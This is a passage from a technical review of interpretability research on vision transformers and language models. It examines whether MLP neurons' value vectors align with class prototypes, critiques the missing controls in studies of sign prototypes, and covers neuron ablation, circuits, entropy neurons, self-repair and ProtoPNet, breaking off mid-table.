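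None of these studies tracked the cosines between value vectors and head rows while a vision transformer trained. Saved checkpoints would be enough to measure them, using centred rows from both each checkpoint's own head and the final head. Training one copy with a fixed head and another with fixed value vectors would then show how much of the alignment comes from the neurons and how much from the rows.

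## How many neurons write a class, and do they fire only for it?

Nobody has counted the neurons that write a class in a vision transformer, and no experiment shows that such neurons fire only for that class. Neurons in late layers often respond to recognisable objects, but the main evidence that groups of neurons write a category's pattern lacks a necessary control. Only one vision transformer test chose neurons by when they fire, and those neurons' value vectors matched the category's pattern barely better than chance.

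### When a neuron fires and what it adds

Aligned neurons can explain why a network predicts "leopard" only if their keys make them fire on leopards and their value vectors add the leopard direction. A neuron's key need not match its value, so four combinations are possible. The examples are invented.

| | Adds the leopard direction | Adds something else |
|---|---|---|
| Fires mainly on leopards | Detects leopards and raises the leopard score | Detects leopards and lowers the jaguar score |
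| Fires on many things | Detects any spotted fur and raises the leopard score | Detects bright patches and adds information about brightness |

Prototype alignment finds the neurons in the left column but can't distinguish the leopard detector from the spotted-fur detector. Recording activations finds the neurons in the top row but doesn't show what they add to the class scores. The spotted-fur neuron helps to classify leopards, but it also raises the leopard score on images of jaguars, so other neurons have to outweigh it there.

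A common index of class selectivity is the difference between a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. It is 0 for a neuron with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a neuron that fires only for one class.

A neuron's index can be close to 1 even if it fires mostly on other classes. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of leopard images and 1% of all other images, always with the same strength. Its index is (0.90 − 0.01)/(0.90 + 0.01), or 0.98. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the neuron fires on 45 leopard images and about 500 others. Only 8% of the images it fires on are of leopards, though it could still be useful for recognising them.

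### Matching single neurons to sign patterns

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, studied the value side in language models, using only the signs of the numbers in the residual stream. For a category such as animals, the method takes 50 example words and looks for dimensions whose sign separates them from the rest of the vocabulary. If $p_c$ is the share of the category's words with a positive number in dimension $d$, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the share for the vocabulary, the dimension's score is

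$$\text{AUC}_d = \frac{1 + |p_c - p_{\text{rest}}|}{2}$$

The category's sign prototype lists the dimensions that score at least 0.75, which requires a difference of 50 percentage points, and the expected sign for each. A new word belongs to the category to the extent that its signs match the list.

To look for the neurons that write such patterns, Nalagatla built 1,500 sign prototypes per model without any labels. Each prototype consists of the dimensions on which a random word and the 20 words with the most similar signs all have the same sign. In the language model Qwen 3.5-4B, a prototype contains about 900 of the 2,560 dimensions on average. Nalagatla then compared each prototype with the signs of every value vector in the MLP layer just before it. A random value vector would match about half of the signs.

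The headline result compares two figures that use different criteria. In trained models, up to 20% of sign prototypes have a neuron that matches more than 70% of their signs, but this leaves out dimensions where the neuron's weight is small. The figure for random weights is 0%, counting every dimension. Trained models do much worse when every dimension is counted.

| Model | Trained, small weights left out | Trained, all dimensions | Random or shuffled weights, all dimensions |
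|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 20.1% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 19.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Training still makes a difference, since random weights produced no matches, but random weights had practically no chance of reaching the 70% of matching signs needed to pass. Over 900 dimensions, a random vector matches 50% of the signs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so 70% is 12 standard deviations above the average.

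Leaving out small weights makes the threshold easier to reach by chance. If 100 dimensions remained, the standard deviation would be 5 percentage points, and the best of Qwen's 9,216 neurons would typically match about 69% of the signs with random weights. The 20% should therefore be compared with a control that also leaves out small weights.

Most sign prototypes have no neuron that matches them closely. In Qwen, the best neuron typically matches 58.3% of a prototype's signs, only slightly more than the roughly 56% expected from the best of 9,216 random neurons.

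### Why groups of neurons match so well

Nalagatla then tested whether groups of neurons write the patterns together. For each sign prototype, the test ranks all neurons by how many of the prototype's signs their value vectors match, takes the top 200, and gives each dimension the sign that most of those vectors have. In Qwen, this majority vote typically matches 78.6% of a prototype's signs, and it matches more than 70% for 99.9% of the prototypes.

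The test behind these figures picks neurons because they match the pattern and then measures how well they match it, so random neurons picked this way would also score high. The following calculation, which isn't in *Bag of Dims*, assumes that all the signs are independent.

- A random value vector matches half of the 900 signs on average, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{900}$, or 0.0167.
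- The best 200 of 9,216 neurons are the top 2.2%. In a normal distribution, the top 2.2% lie 2.39 standard deviations above the mean on average, so these neurons match about 0.5 + 2.39 × 0.0167 = 0.54 of the signs.
- On any one dimension, about 108 of the 200 votes are therefore correct, with a standard deviation of about 7. The vote is right when more than 100 are correct:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{200 \times 0.54 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.54 \times 0.46}}\right) \approx \Phi(1.13) \approx 0.87$$

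Here $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. By this formula, 200 random neurons should match about 87% of the signs, more than the 78.6% measured in the trained model. Almost every sign prototype would also pass the 70% threshold with random neurons. The following comparison for Qwen applies the same calculation to other group sizes.

| Neurons in the group | Measured in the trained model | Expected from random neurons |
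|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.635 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.704 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.786 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.876 | 0.96 |

With 200 neurons, the expected figure is also higher than the measured one in the other three models. In Gemma, for example, the expected figure is about 0.92 and the measured figure is 0.845.

This doesn't mean that trained neurons write the patterns worse than random ones. Real value vectors resemble one another, so neurons picked for the same reason tend to be wrong on the same dimensions, and each extra vote adds less. A realistic control would therefore probably score below 0.87. According to the abstract, random weights never reproduce the link between groups of neurons and features, but the control with random and shuffled weights covers only single neurons. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a control for groups.

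A simple fix would be to choose the neurons using half of a pattern's dimensions and test their vote on the other half. Random neurons would then match only about 50% of those dimensions, and a clearly higher match would be evidence that the group writes the pattern.

Flipping signs in the residual stream gives better evidence that the patterns themselves are spread across many dimensions. When Nalagatla reversed all the signs of a concept's pattern near the output, the average logit of the concept's words fell by 5 to 24 in 18 of 20 cases. Reversing fewer than about 200 to 500 dimensions had little effect. But a single value vector can change all 2,560 dimensions at once, so we can't infer from this how many neurons are involved.

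Recognising a concept from the residual stream is also different from raising its score. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, a later version of the same work, compared the dimensions whose signs best identify a concept with those that the output matrix favours for it. The two were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11 in four language models. A neuron could therefore match a sign prototype perfectly and still do little for the corresponding logit. They describe their measurements of neuron activations as correlational and don't claim that these neurons cause a concept to be written.

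### Do the neurons that fire for a category also write it?

*Bag of Dims* also tests two vision transformers of the same size: ViT-Base, trained on labelled images, and DINOv2, trained without labels. The tests use 1,000 ImageNet images and 12 broad categories, such as dogs, insects and furniture.

In the first test, Nalagatla found the neuron whose value vector best matches each category's sign prototype. In ViT-Base, these neurons matched 79% of the signs in their own category's prototype and 49% of the signs in other categories' prototypes. In DINOv2, the figures were 69% and 49%.

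Choosing the best neuron inflates the first figure here as well. If the sign prototypes had 50 dimensions, like those in the same paper's detection test for animals, the best of 3,072 random neurons would match about 75% of the signs for the chosen category and about 50% for any other. ViT-Base would be slightly above that 75% and DINOv2 below it. Comparing with other categories can't correct for this, because the neuron was chosen only for its match to the one category.

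The second test avoids this problem because it chooses neurons by when they fire. It ranks them by how often they fire on images of the category minus how often they fire on all images, then compares the value vectors of the most selective ones with the category's sign prototype. In ViT-Base, these vectors matched 52% of the prototype's signs, compared with 50% for randomly chosen neurons. In DINOv2, both figures were 50%.

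Even a weak tendency to match the signs should have been visible in a vote. If each selective neuron matched 55% of the signs, a vote among 20 independent neurons would match about 67%, and a vote among 50 about 76%. The results table gives the group size as 20 in one place and 50 in another, and its caption describes the result as an average over neurons, not a vote. If it is an average, 52% would correspond to a vote of about 61% with 50 neurons, which is still weak.

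Nalagatla concludes that the category structure is in the directions the neurons write, not in how often they fire. But a value vector's effect on a prediction scales with its neuron's activation, so something must still make the neurons' total effect differ between cats and dogs. The difference could come from how strongly the neurons fire, which this test ignores. A neuron that is always active, but ten times more strongly on cats, would have no selectivity by firing rate. The difference could also come from attention layers or earlier MLP layers.

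This test differs in almost every respect from the one Vilas and colleagues used to find high key-value agreement in late MLP layers, where the most active neurons often favoured the correct class, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Vilas and colleagues | Nalagatla |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | All layers, with a peak in the second-to-last MLP layer | Patterns from the last layer |
| Token | All tokens | Patterns from the class token |
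| Categories | 1,000 classes in most networks | 12 broad categories |
| Direction | Class prototypes | Sign prototypes |
| Neurons | The five most active for each token | The most selective across images |
| Measure | Whether a neuron's five top classes include the correct one | Share of matching signs |

A neuron for one breed of dog fires on only a few of the 118 dog images, so it gets a low selectivity score for dogs. The choice of categories therefore matters. So does the direction, because a value vector can raise the score for "beagle" without having the signs that dogs typically share. The most active neurons on a token may not be selective at all.

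Both findings could therefore be true. The neurons active on a beagle may favour beagles and similar breeds but also fire on many other animals. Like the spotted-fur neuron, they would then write class directions without firing only for one class. A researcher could test this by measuring each neuron's selectivity for the 1,000 classes and its alignment with the centred class prototypes, in the same layer and on the same tokens. If class detectors write their own class, the two measures should correlate.

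### What makes late neurons fire

Labelling units by the images that activate them gives further evidence about what they fire for. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in four vision transformers, using about 113,000 images and a list of 20,000 common English words. They used CLIP to score how well each word fits each image, then gave each unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most. They kept only labels that scored above their layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer with a label.

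In the first layers, many units had the same simple labels. For example, 19 units in the first layer of the supervised network were labelled "green". Colour labels almost disappeared by the last layer, while labels for objects, animals and plants became common. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled from fewer than 100, and most labels in the late layers belonged to only one or two units.

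This supports the idea that late layers respond to more class-like content, but Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 outputs of each MLP layer rather than its 3,072 neurons. Each output is a sum over all the neurons in the layer and has no key or value vector of its own. The labels also depend on the images that activate an output most, so an output labelled "elephant" could respond more weakly to many other things.

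Dong, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *ReMem*, studied the neurons themselves. They divided the images into as many groups as there are classes and paired each group with a separate group of neurons. The "expertness" of a layer is the largest share of its total squared activation that such a division can place within the pairs:

$$e = \max \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in X_k} E_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} E_{ij}^2}$$

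where $E_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $j$, and $U_k$ and $X_k$ are the paired groups of neurons and images. Expertness is 1 if every group of images activates only its own neurons. It was higher in the late MLP layers of more strongly pre-trained networks, although the very last layers often weren't the highest.

High expertness means that different images use different neurons, but the groups come from the activations rather than the class labels, so one group could consist of animals on grass. The measure also doesn't show whether any neuron within a group responds to only one class. With 100 groups of equal size, each would have about 31 of a layer's 3,072 neurons, and all of them could respond to several classes in the group.

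Dong and colleagues also point out a drawback of specialisation. If the same few neurons produce a layer's output for all images in a group, those outputs become similar and lose information that distinguishes the images. In their experiments, removing late MLP layers before fine-tuning made it easier to reconstruct the input image from the network's final features. This fits the idea that late MLP layers emphasise what a group of images has in common.

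One way to see what individual neurons respond to is to synthesise images for those whose removal most changes the final class token on any single image. For the ten strongest in the second-to-last MLP layer of a ViT-Base, these images showed complete objects, and each closely resembled the real image that its neuron affected most. Images for neurons in early layers and in smaller networks rarely showed recognisable objects.

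The ten neurons are only 0.3% of the layer, and Dong and colleagues chose each one because it had an extreme effect on one image. They suggest that each neuron may be enough to recognise a similar class of examples. But a neuron that produces a clear picture of one object can still fire for others, and the change in the class token could be in a direction that doesn't affect the class scores.

### Why neurons may have to be shared

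Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Classes may have to share neurons for a similar reason. A late layer in the Base vision transformer has about three neurons for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it may also need neurons for textures, parts and positions. With the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K, the same layer would have about seven classes per neuron.

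A layer can identify a class even if none of its neurons fires only for that class. Suppose one neuron fires on leopards and jaguars, another on leopards and cheetahs, and a third on jaguars and cheetahs. Each adds 1 to the scores of its two classes. A leopard activates the first two neurons, which together add 2 to the leopard score and 1 each to the jaguar and cheetah scores, so the layer's contribution is highest for leopard.

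If each class uses a different pair of neurons, 46 neurons are enough for 1,000 classes, because they form 1,035 pairs. But images containing several classes can be ambiguous. If one class uses neurons 1 and 2 and another uses neurons 3 and 4, an image containing both activates all four neurons. An image containing the class that uses neurons 1 and 3 and the class that uses neurons 2 and 4 activates the same four. Sharing works best when few features are present at once, so the hypothesis predicts it mainly for rare features.

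Nalagatla and colleagues question how much superposition matters in real transformers. They point out that a network with $D$ dimensions could give every concept its own sign pattern, since there are $3^D - 1$ possible patterns, counting those that use only some of the dimensions. They also found that the signs of different dimensions are almost independent in four language models. Knowing one sign gave on average at most 0.0036 bits about another, out of a possible 1 bit.

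But the number of possible patterns doesn't determine how many a network can use together. A dimension has only one sign at a time, so two concepts that need opposite signs in the same dimension interfere when both are present.

A small test network that Nalagatla and colleagues trained also shows that nearly independent signs are compatible with superposition. With 100 possible features and 20 dimensions, it learned to represent 41 features, so features had to share dimensions. Yet the signs of two dimensions shared only about 0.006 bits of information on average, not much more than in the language models. Nalagatla and colleagues say that they don't refute superposition. They also measured dimensions of the residual stream, so neurons could still respond to several classes even if those dimensions were fully independent.

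## Does a neuron's alignment with a class cause the prediction?

Alignment has a direct causal role only at the end of the network. When a neuron in the last MLP layer fires on the class token, the dot product of its value vector with the class prototype determines how much it adds to the class's logit. In earlier layers, alignment is only a rough guide to a neuron's effect. Researchers have changed the predictions of vision transformers by switching off as few as 12 neurons per image, but they chose those neurons for their effect on the output rather than their alignment.

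### What a causal test needs

To test whether alignment causes leopard predictions, a researcher could take the 20 neurons in a layer whose value vectors align best with the centred leopard prototype. She could then match each one with a control neuron that fires equally strongly, both on leopard images and on average, and whose value vector is equally long but has a cosine near zero with the prototype. If alignment matters, switching off the aligned neurons should lower the leopard logit, relative to the logits of similar animals, more than switching off the controls. Making the aligned neurons fire on pictures of jaguars should also push the prediction towards leopard.

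The controls are necessary because removing any large contribution can disturb a network. Researchers can choose the aligned neurons from the weights alone, so the test images don't influence the choice.

She also has to decide what "switching off" means. Setting an activation to zero removes even what the neuron adds to every image alike. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average $\bar a_j$ over many images instead. It removes only what varies between images, which is the part that can explain why one image gets "leopard" and another "jaguar". In the last MLP layer, mean ablation changes the class's logit by

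$$-\frac{(a_j-\bar a_j)\,(\tilde e_c\cdot v_j)}{\sigma}$$

as long as $\sigma$ stays constant. With activations and lengths matched, an aligned neuron must have a larger effect on this logit than its control. The experiment can then only show whether the effect is large enough to change predictions. In earlier layers the outcome is open.

Published experiments cover parts of this test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, switched off and amplified single neurons in four vision transformers, but without matched controls. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used size-matched controls in CLIP but intervened on connections between whole components. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* comes closest to choosing neurons by alignment, but the relevant experiment changed the images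 instead of the neurons.

### Class-selective neurons in convolutional networks

In an earlier causal study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues asked whether a network needs neurons that fire for only one class. They found that a neuron's class selectivity poorly predicts its importance for the task, and that networks that generalise well depend less on any single direction.

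Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed neurons' class selectivity by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises it. Reducing selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

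These results suggest that a classifier doesn't need a dedicated detector for each class. They are less relevant to prototype alignment, because a neuron can add a class's direction without being selective for that class. Training with a penalty may also produce a different solution from ordinary training, so we can't infer from these results what selective neurons do in a network that has them.

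### Switching off single neurons in vision transformers

Wang and colleagues studied three supervised vision transformers and MAE-B/16, which first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. For each image, their algorithm builds what they call a neuron path by selecting one MLP neuron per layer, starting with the first layer. It scores each candidate together with the neurons already selected and keeps the one with the highest joint score for the correct class. The researchers then set the path's neurons to zero, or doubled their activations, and measured the change in accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. For comparison, they did the same with the most active neuron in each layer.

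| Network | Neurons changed | Path set to zero | Most active set to zero | Path doubled | Most active doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | −2.40 | +0.07 | +2.04 | −0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | −3.81 | −0.15 | +3.06 | −0.45 |
| ViT-L/32 | 24 | −5.28 | +0.16 | +5.02 | −0.86 |
| MAE-B/16 | 12 | −26.50 | −2.80 | +7.28 | −1.00 |

The changes are in percentage points. Twelve neurons are only 0.03% of the 36,864 in a Base model, so some individual neurons clearly affect predictions.

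Removing the most active neuron from every layer of the supervised networks changed accuracy by at most 0.16 points, so strong firing alone is a poor sign that the network depends on a neuron. This result is relevant to the key-value agreement rate, which Vilas and colleagues computed from the five most active neurons per token. However, removing five neurons per layer might change accuracy more, and a neuron in a late layer that is both active and aligned might matter more than the average active one.

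The direction of the path results is less informative than their size. The algorithm uses each image's correct label to find neurons that push that image towards the right answer, so removing them should lower accuracy and doubling them should raise it.

The joint score is also a flawed measure of the neurons' joint effect. Let $a_l$ be the activation of the selected neuron in layer $l$. Let $s_l$ be the average sensitivity of the correct class's probability to that neuron while all the selected neurons grow from zero to their normal activations. The growth then changes the probability by the expression on the left, but Wang and colleagues use the one on the right:

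$$\sum_l a_l s_l \qquad\qquad \Big(\sum_l a_l\Big)\Big(\sum_l s_l\Big)$$

Suppose one neuron has activation 2 and sensitivity 0.01, and another has activation 0.1 and sensitivity 0.5. Together they change the probability by 0.07, but their joint score is 1.07, mostly because the score multiplies the first neuron's activation by the second's sensitivity. In ViT-L/32 the reported score is 1.01, although no probability can change by more than 1. MAE-B/16 has by far the lowest score, 0.0095, yet it loses the most accuracy. The accuracy changes are still valid because they come from interventions, but more influential neurons might have been found with a better score.

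The same neurons often recur in the paths of images from one class, and similar classes tend to share neurons. We would expect this pattern if the claim about aligned neurons were true, but we would also expect it from the selection method, which looks for neurons that raise the same class's probability in every image of that class. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the selected value vectors align with the class prototypes. Calculating this alignment requires only the weights and would connect their results directly to the claim.

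They also tested whether a few neurons are enough to classify an image. For each class, they used 40 images to find the five neurons per layer that appeared most often, set all other MLP neurons to zero, and classified 10 further images of the class. Accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they kept the five most active neurons per layer, so choosing neurons by influence rather than activity raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

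This design may also reveal the answer to the network, because the true class of the image determines which set of neurons it gets. If the leopard set adds the leopard direction whatever the picture shows, the network will classify leopards correctly even if it recognises very little. Running pictures of jaguars with the leopard set would test this. If the network classified them as leopards, that would be strong evidence that those neurons write the class, but it would also mean that the 54.1% overstates how well the reduced network recognises images.

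### Circuits and steering

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a particular task. Żukowska and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each of several classes. They treated each attention head and each MLP layer as a unit, and any route between two units through the residual stream as a connection. For the zebra class, for example, they paired each photograph of a zebra with a copy in which an image generator had replaced the zebra with background. They went through the connections one at a time, swapped in the signal from the copy without the zebra, and discarded the connection if the zebra logit hardly fell.

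In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified images of their own class almost perfectly. But a circuit could also do this by favouring its class regardless of the image. In a further check on CLIP, circuits merged from two classes could distinguish between those classes.

Circuits are too coarse to settle whether aligned neurons cause the prediction. An MLP layer counts as one unit, so a circuit can show that the layer's output matters for predicting zebras, but not which of its 3,072 neurons are responsible. The circuits also aren't unique. Pairs of circuits from repeated searches for the same class shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences as redundancy in the network, although the search also adds some randomness. Circuits became more consistent when the search used more images.

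They then used circuits to steer CLIP, which means changing its internal vectors to change its output in a chosen way. They targeted the typographic attack, in which a word written on a picture makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. For each unit in the attack's circuit, they computed the average difference between its output with and without the text, then subtracted the part of the output that lay along the direction of that difference. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Steering connections outside the circuit didn't stop the attack unless it also badly damaged accuracy.

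In another of their experiments, CLIP had to match photographs with captions, some of which had words for weapons inserted. Steering along the circuits for three weapon classes lowered the rate of matches with manipulated captions from 11.7% to about 5%. But steering along random sets of connections of the same size also lowered it, to about 9%. So around 40% of the improvement came from intervening at all, regardless of which connections were chosen. Removing aligned neurons without controls could similarly make them seem more important than they are.

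The steering results show that directions in a vision transformer can control its output, but those directions came from differences between activations, not from class prototypes or value vectors.

### Neurons that act through later layers

A value vector at right angles to a class prototype can still raise the class's score if a later attention layer changes its direction. Suppose an attention head gives image token $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$ and multiplies its vector by a matrix $W$ before adding it to the class token. Leaving normalisation aside, a neuron with activation $a_{j,i}$ on that token then contributes

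$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, a_{j,i}\Big)\,(e_c\cdot W v_j)$$

to the logit. The relevant alignment is therefore between the prototype and $Wv_j$, not $v_j$ itself.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt add up a neuron's contributions to the output through all later attention heads. CLIP has no classification head, so it compares the image's vector with a text vector for each class name. Their earlier work found that the direct contributions of CLIP's MLP layers are almost the same for every image. A neuron's direct alignment with a text vector can therefore explain very little about why two images get different classes.

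The contributions through attention vary much more. They matter most for neurons in layers 8 to 10 of a 12-layer CLIP, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. They are also fairly simple. In layer 9, a single output direction captures 48.2% of the variance for the images on which a neuron has its largest effects. Replacing every neuron's contribution with a varying amount of its main direction, plus a constant, barely changes accuracy.

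Gandelsman and colleagues used these directions to create pictures that would mislead CLIP. For dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons whose directions lay closest to the line between the two text vectors and found words that described those directions. A language model wrote scenes containing a dog and some of the things those words named, and an image generator drew them. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 of these dog pictures as deer over three runs. Words from 100 random neurons produced 0.3 errors, and words chosen directly for similarity to the difference between the text vectors produced 3.3. For four other pairs of classes, 5 to 8 out of 100 pictures made with the method misled CLIP.

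This is evidence that alignment measured after the attention step predicts effects. The evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the pictures rather than the neurons. The random neurons also didn't have to match the chosen ones in activation or size, and most of the pictures did not mislead CLIP.

The neurons with the strongest effects on a class also tend to activate where the object appears in the image. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the activation maps of 200 such neurons and used the result to separate objects from their backgrounds. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method based on direct contributions. But many of these neurons affect several concepts. One, for example, pushes the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

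In a supervised vision transformer, a researcher could compute $e_c \cdot Wv_j$ for the neurons in block 11 and the attention heads in block 12. Neurons that look unrelated to a class might align with it after a head transforms their output, and some that look aligned might lose their alignment.

### Neurons that change confidence without favouring a class

Neurons can also affect the output through the final LayerNorm. A neuron that adds a long vector at right angles to every class prototype contributes nothing directly to the logits, but it can increase $\sigma$ and so shrink every logit by the same factor.

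Suppose leopard, jaguar and cheetah have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If we ignore the constants that the LayerNorm and the head add, a neuron that doubles $\sigma$ halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%. Leopard is still the top prediction, but with much less confidence. This neuron doesn't favour any class over another, unlike the neuron with zero cosine that raises the probability of cat by lowering dog's logit.

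Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found entropy neurons in the last MLP layer of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons have long value vectors but barely favour any word over another. In the smallest GPT-2, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the word scores, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

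Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by mean-ablating one neuron at a time, once letting $\sigma$ change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two ablations had about the same effect on the model's loss. For six entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when $\sigma$ was held fixed, and in some cases only a small fraction remained.

One of these neurons keeps GPT-2 from becoming too confident when a text repeats itself. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

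They also describe neurons that raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Such a neuron shifts probability between common and rare words without targeting any particular word. An image classifier would be less likely to develop such neurons if its classes were equally common, as in ImageNet.

The experiments covered only language models, but vision transformers could also contain entropy neurons, especially the network with 100 classes, where most directions have no effect on any class score. A researcher could look for long value vectors in those directions using the weights alone. Such neurons leave the ranking of classes almost unchanged, so they wouldn't contradict an explanation of which class the network predicts, but any explanation of the probability it assigns to that class would be incomplete without them.

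### Other components can compensate

Removing a neuron can also have less effect than its contribution suggests, because later layers respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might teach a network to cope with losses. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the word that currently ranks highest.

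This push against the leading word can by itself look like a repair. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the leopard logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 1. Without the neuron, the later layer no longer subtracts anything, so the leopard logit falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no backup component has replaced the neuron. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation for the removal of single attention heads is imperfect and variable. Part of this compensation comes from the LayerNorm, whose $\sigma$ changes when a head's output is missing.

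The CLIP experiments suggest that self-repair is large in vision models too. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the neurons in layer 9 in two ways. When they replaced only the neurons' contributions through attention and kept everything else fixed, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations and let all later layers respond, it fell only to 52.3%. The second intervention removes more routes from the neurons to the output but lowers accuracy less, which they attribute to self-repair.

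Takatsuki and colleagues saw a similar mismatch for attention heads in a larger CLIP model. They turned each head's direct contribution into a picture and compared the picture with the original image. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the image generally changed the output more, but some heads with a close resemblance had little effect. They suggest self-repair as the likely reason. The size of the contribution could be another, because their method multiplies it by 100 before producing the picture, so a head that adds very little in the right direction can still produce a picture that resembles the image. Prototype alignment also ignores size, so a neuron can align closely with a class prototype while contributing little to the output.

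A small effect after removing an aligned neuron therefore doesn't prove that the neuron contributed nothing to the original prediction. Researchers can measure its direct contribution by removing it while holding the later layers at their original outputs. If they let those layers respond to the removal, they can test whether the prediction depends on the neuron. The direct contribution is more useful for explaining why a particular image was classified as "leopard", but anyone editing the network needs to know how the network responds.

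### How far the direct contribution reaches

A defender of the claim can answer that most of these problems disappear in the last MLP layer. Only the LayerNorm and the head follow it, so no later attention layer can redirect what a neuron adds to the class token, and no later component can compensate for the neuron's loss. The neuron's contribution to the logit can therefore be calculated exactly, up to normalisation.

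The results for random neurons in GPT-2 strengthen this reply. Holding $\sigma$ constant made little difference for these neurons, unlike for the attention heads that Baroni and colleagues tested in the same model. The two studies measured different quantities (loss and logits), but constant $\sigma$ still seems to be a reasonable approximation for most single neurons in the last layer, with entropy neurons as the known exception.

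But the reply covers only a small part of the network. The last MLP layer has one-twelfth of the neurons in a Base model, and only their activations on the class token affect the prediction. Vilas and colleagues found that the link between active MLP neurons and the correct class was closest one block earlier, using a measure dominated by image tokens. What those neurons add to image tokens must pass through the last attention layer to affect the prediction, so the exact formula doesn't apply where the evidence for aligned neurons is strongest.

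A neuron's contribution to a logit may be small even if it can be calculated exactly. The model may score leopard above jaguar mainly because of what attention and earlier layers have already added to the class token. To find out, a researcher could split the difference between the two logits into the shares from aligned neurons in the last MLP layer, that layer's other neurons, and everything else. If the aligned neurons usually contributed most of the difference, they would explain the last step of the prediction well.

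Explaining a smaller share of the prediction could still be useful. Katz and colleagues edited a model with a single output row, which shows that an account based on output directions can guide edits even if it leaves out much of the network. For a vision transformer, such an account might show that certain neurons supplied 1.2 points of leopard's 3-point lead over jaguar. It would still have to explain why those neurons fired on this image, which depends on their key vectors and on all the earlier layers.

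## How do networks built from part prototypes differ?

Networks built from part prototypes compare regions of an image with vectors that each belong to a class, and they calculate every class score from those comparisons. A unit's response can therefore be explained by how close a region of the image is to the unit's part prototype, whereas a neuron's alignment with a class prototype doesn't explain why it fires on a particular image. But aligned neurons occur in networks that nobody designed to be explained, while researchers have to train a part-prototype network for that purpose. Closeness inside the network also doesn't always match the similarity people see.

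### How ProtoPNet scores an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, so each of the 49 patch vectors stands for one region. ProtoPNet also has ten part prototypes per species, 2,000 in total, which are vectors of the same length. For each part prototype $p_j$, it finds the closest patch vector $f$ and converts the squared distance into a similarity score:

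$$s_j = \max_f\, \log\frac{\lVert f-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert f-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Distant patches score close to zero, and the score rises steeply for near matches. If we ignore $\epsilon$, a score of 1.4 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.3, and a score of 6.5 to about 0.0015.

The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results:

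$$z_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j$$

A neuron's contribution to a logit in a vision transformer has the same form, but these contributions make up only part of the logit, whereas ProtoPNet computes the whole score from its 2,000 similarities.

### One prediction from start to finish

Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as an example. The first part prototype of that species matches the bird's head and the second matches its wing. The table gives the similarity, weight and resulting points for three part prototypes of the correct species and three of the red-cockaded woodpecker.

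| Species | First | Second | Third | Class total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 32.736 |
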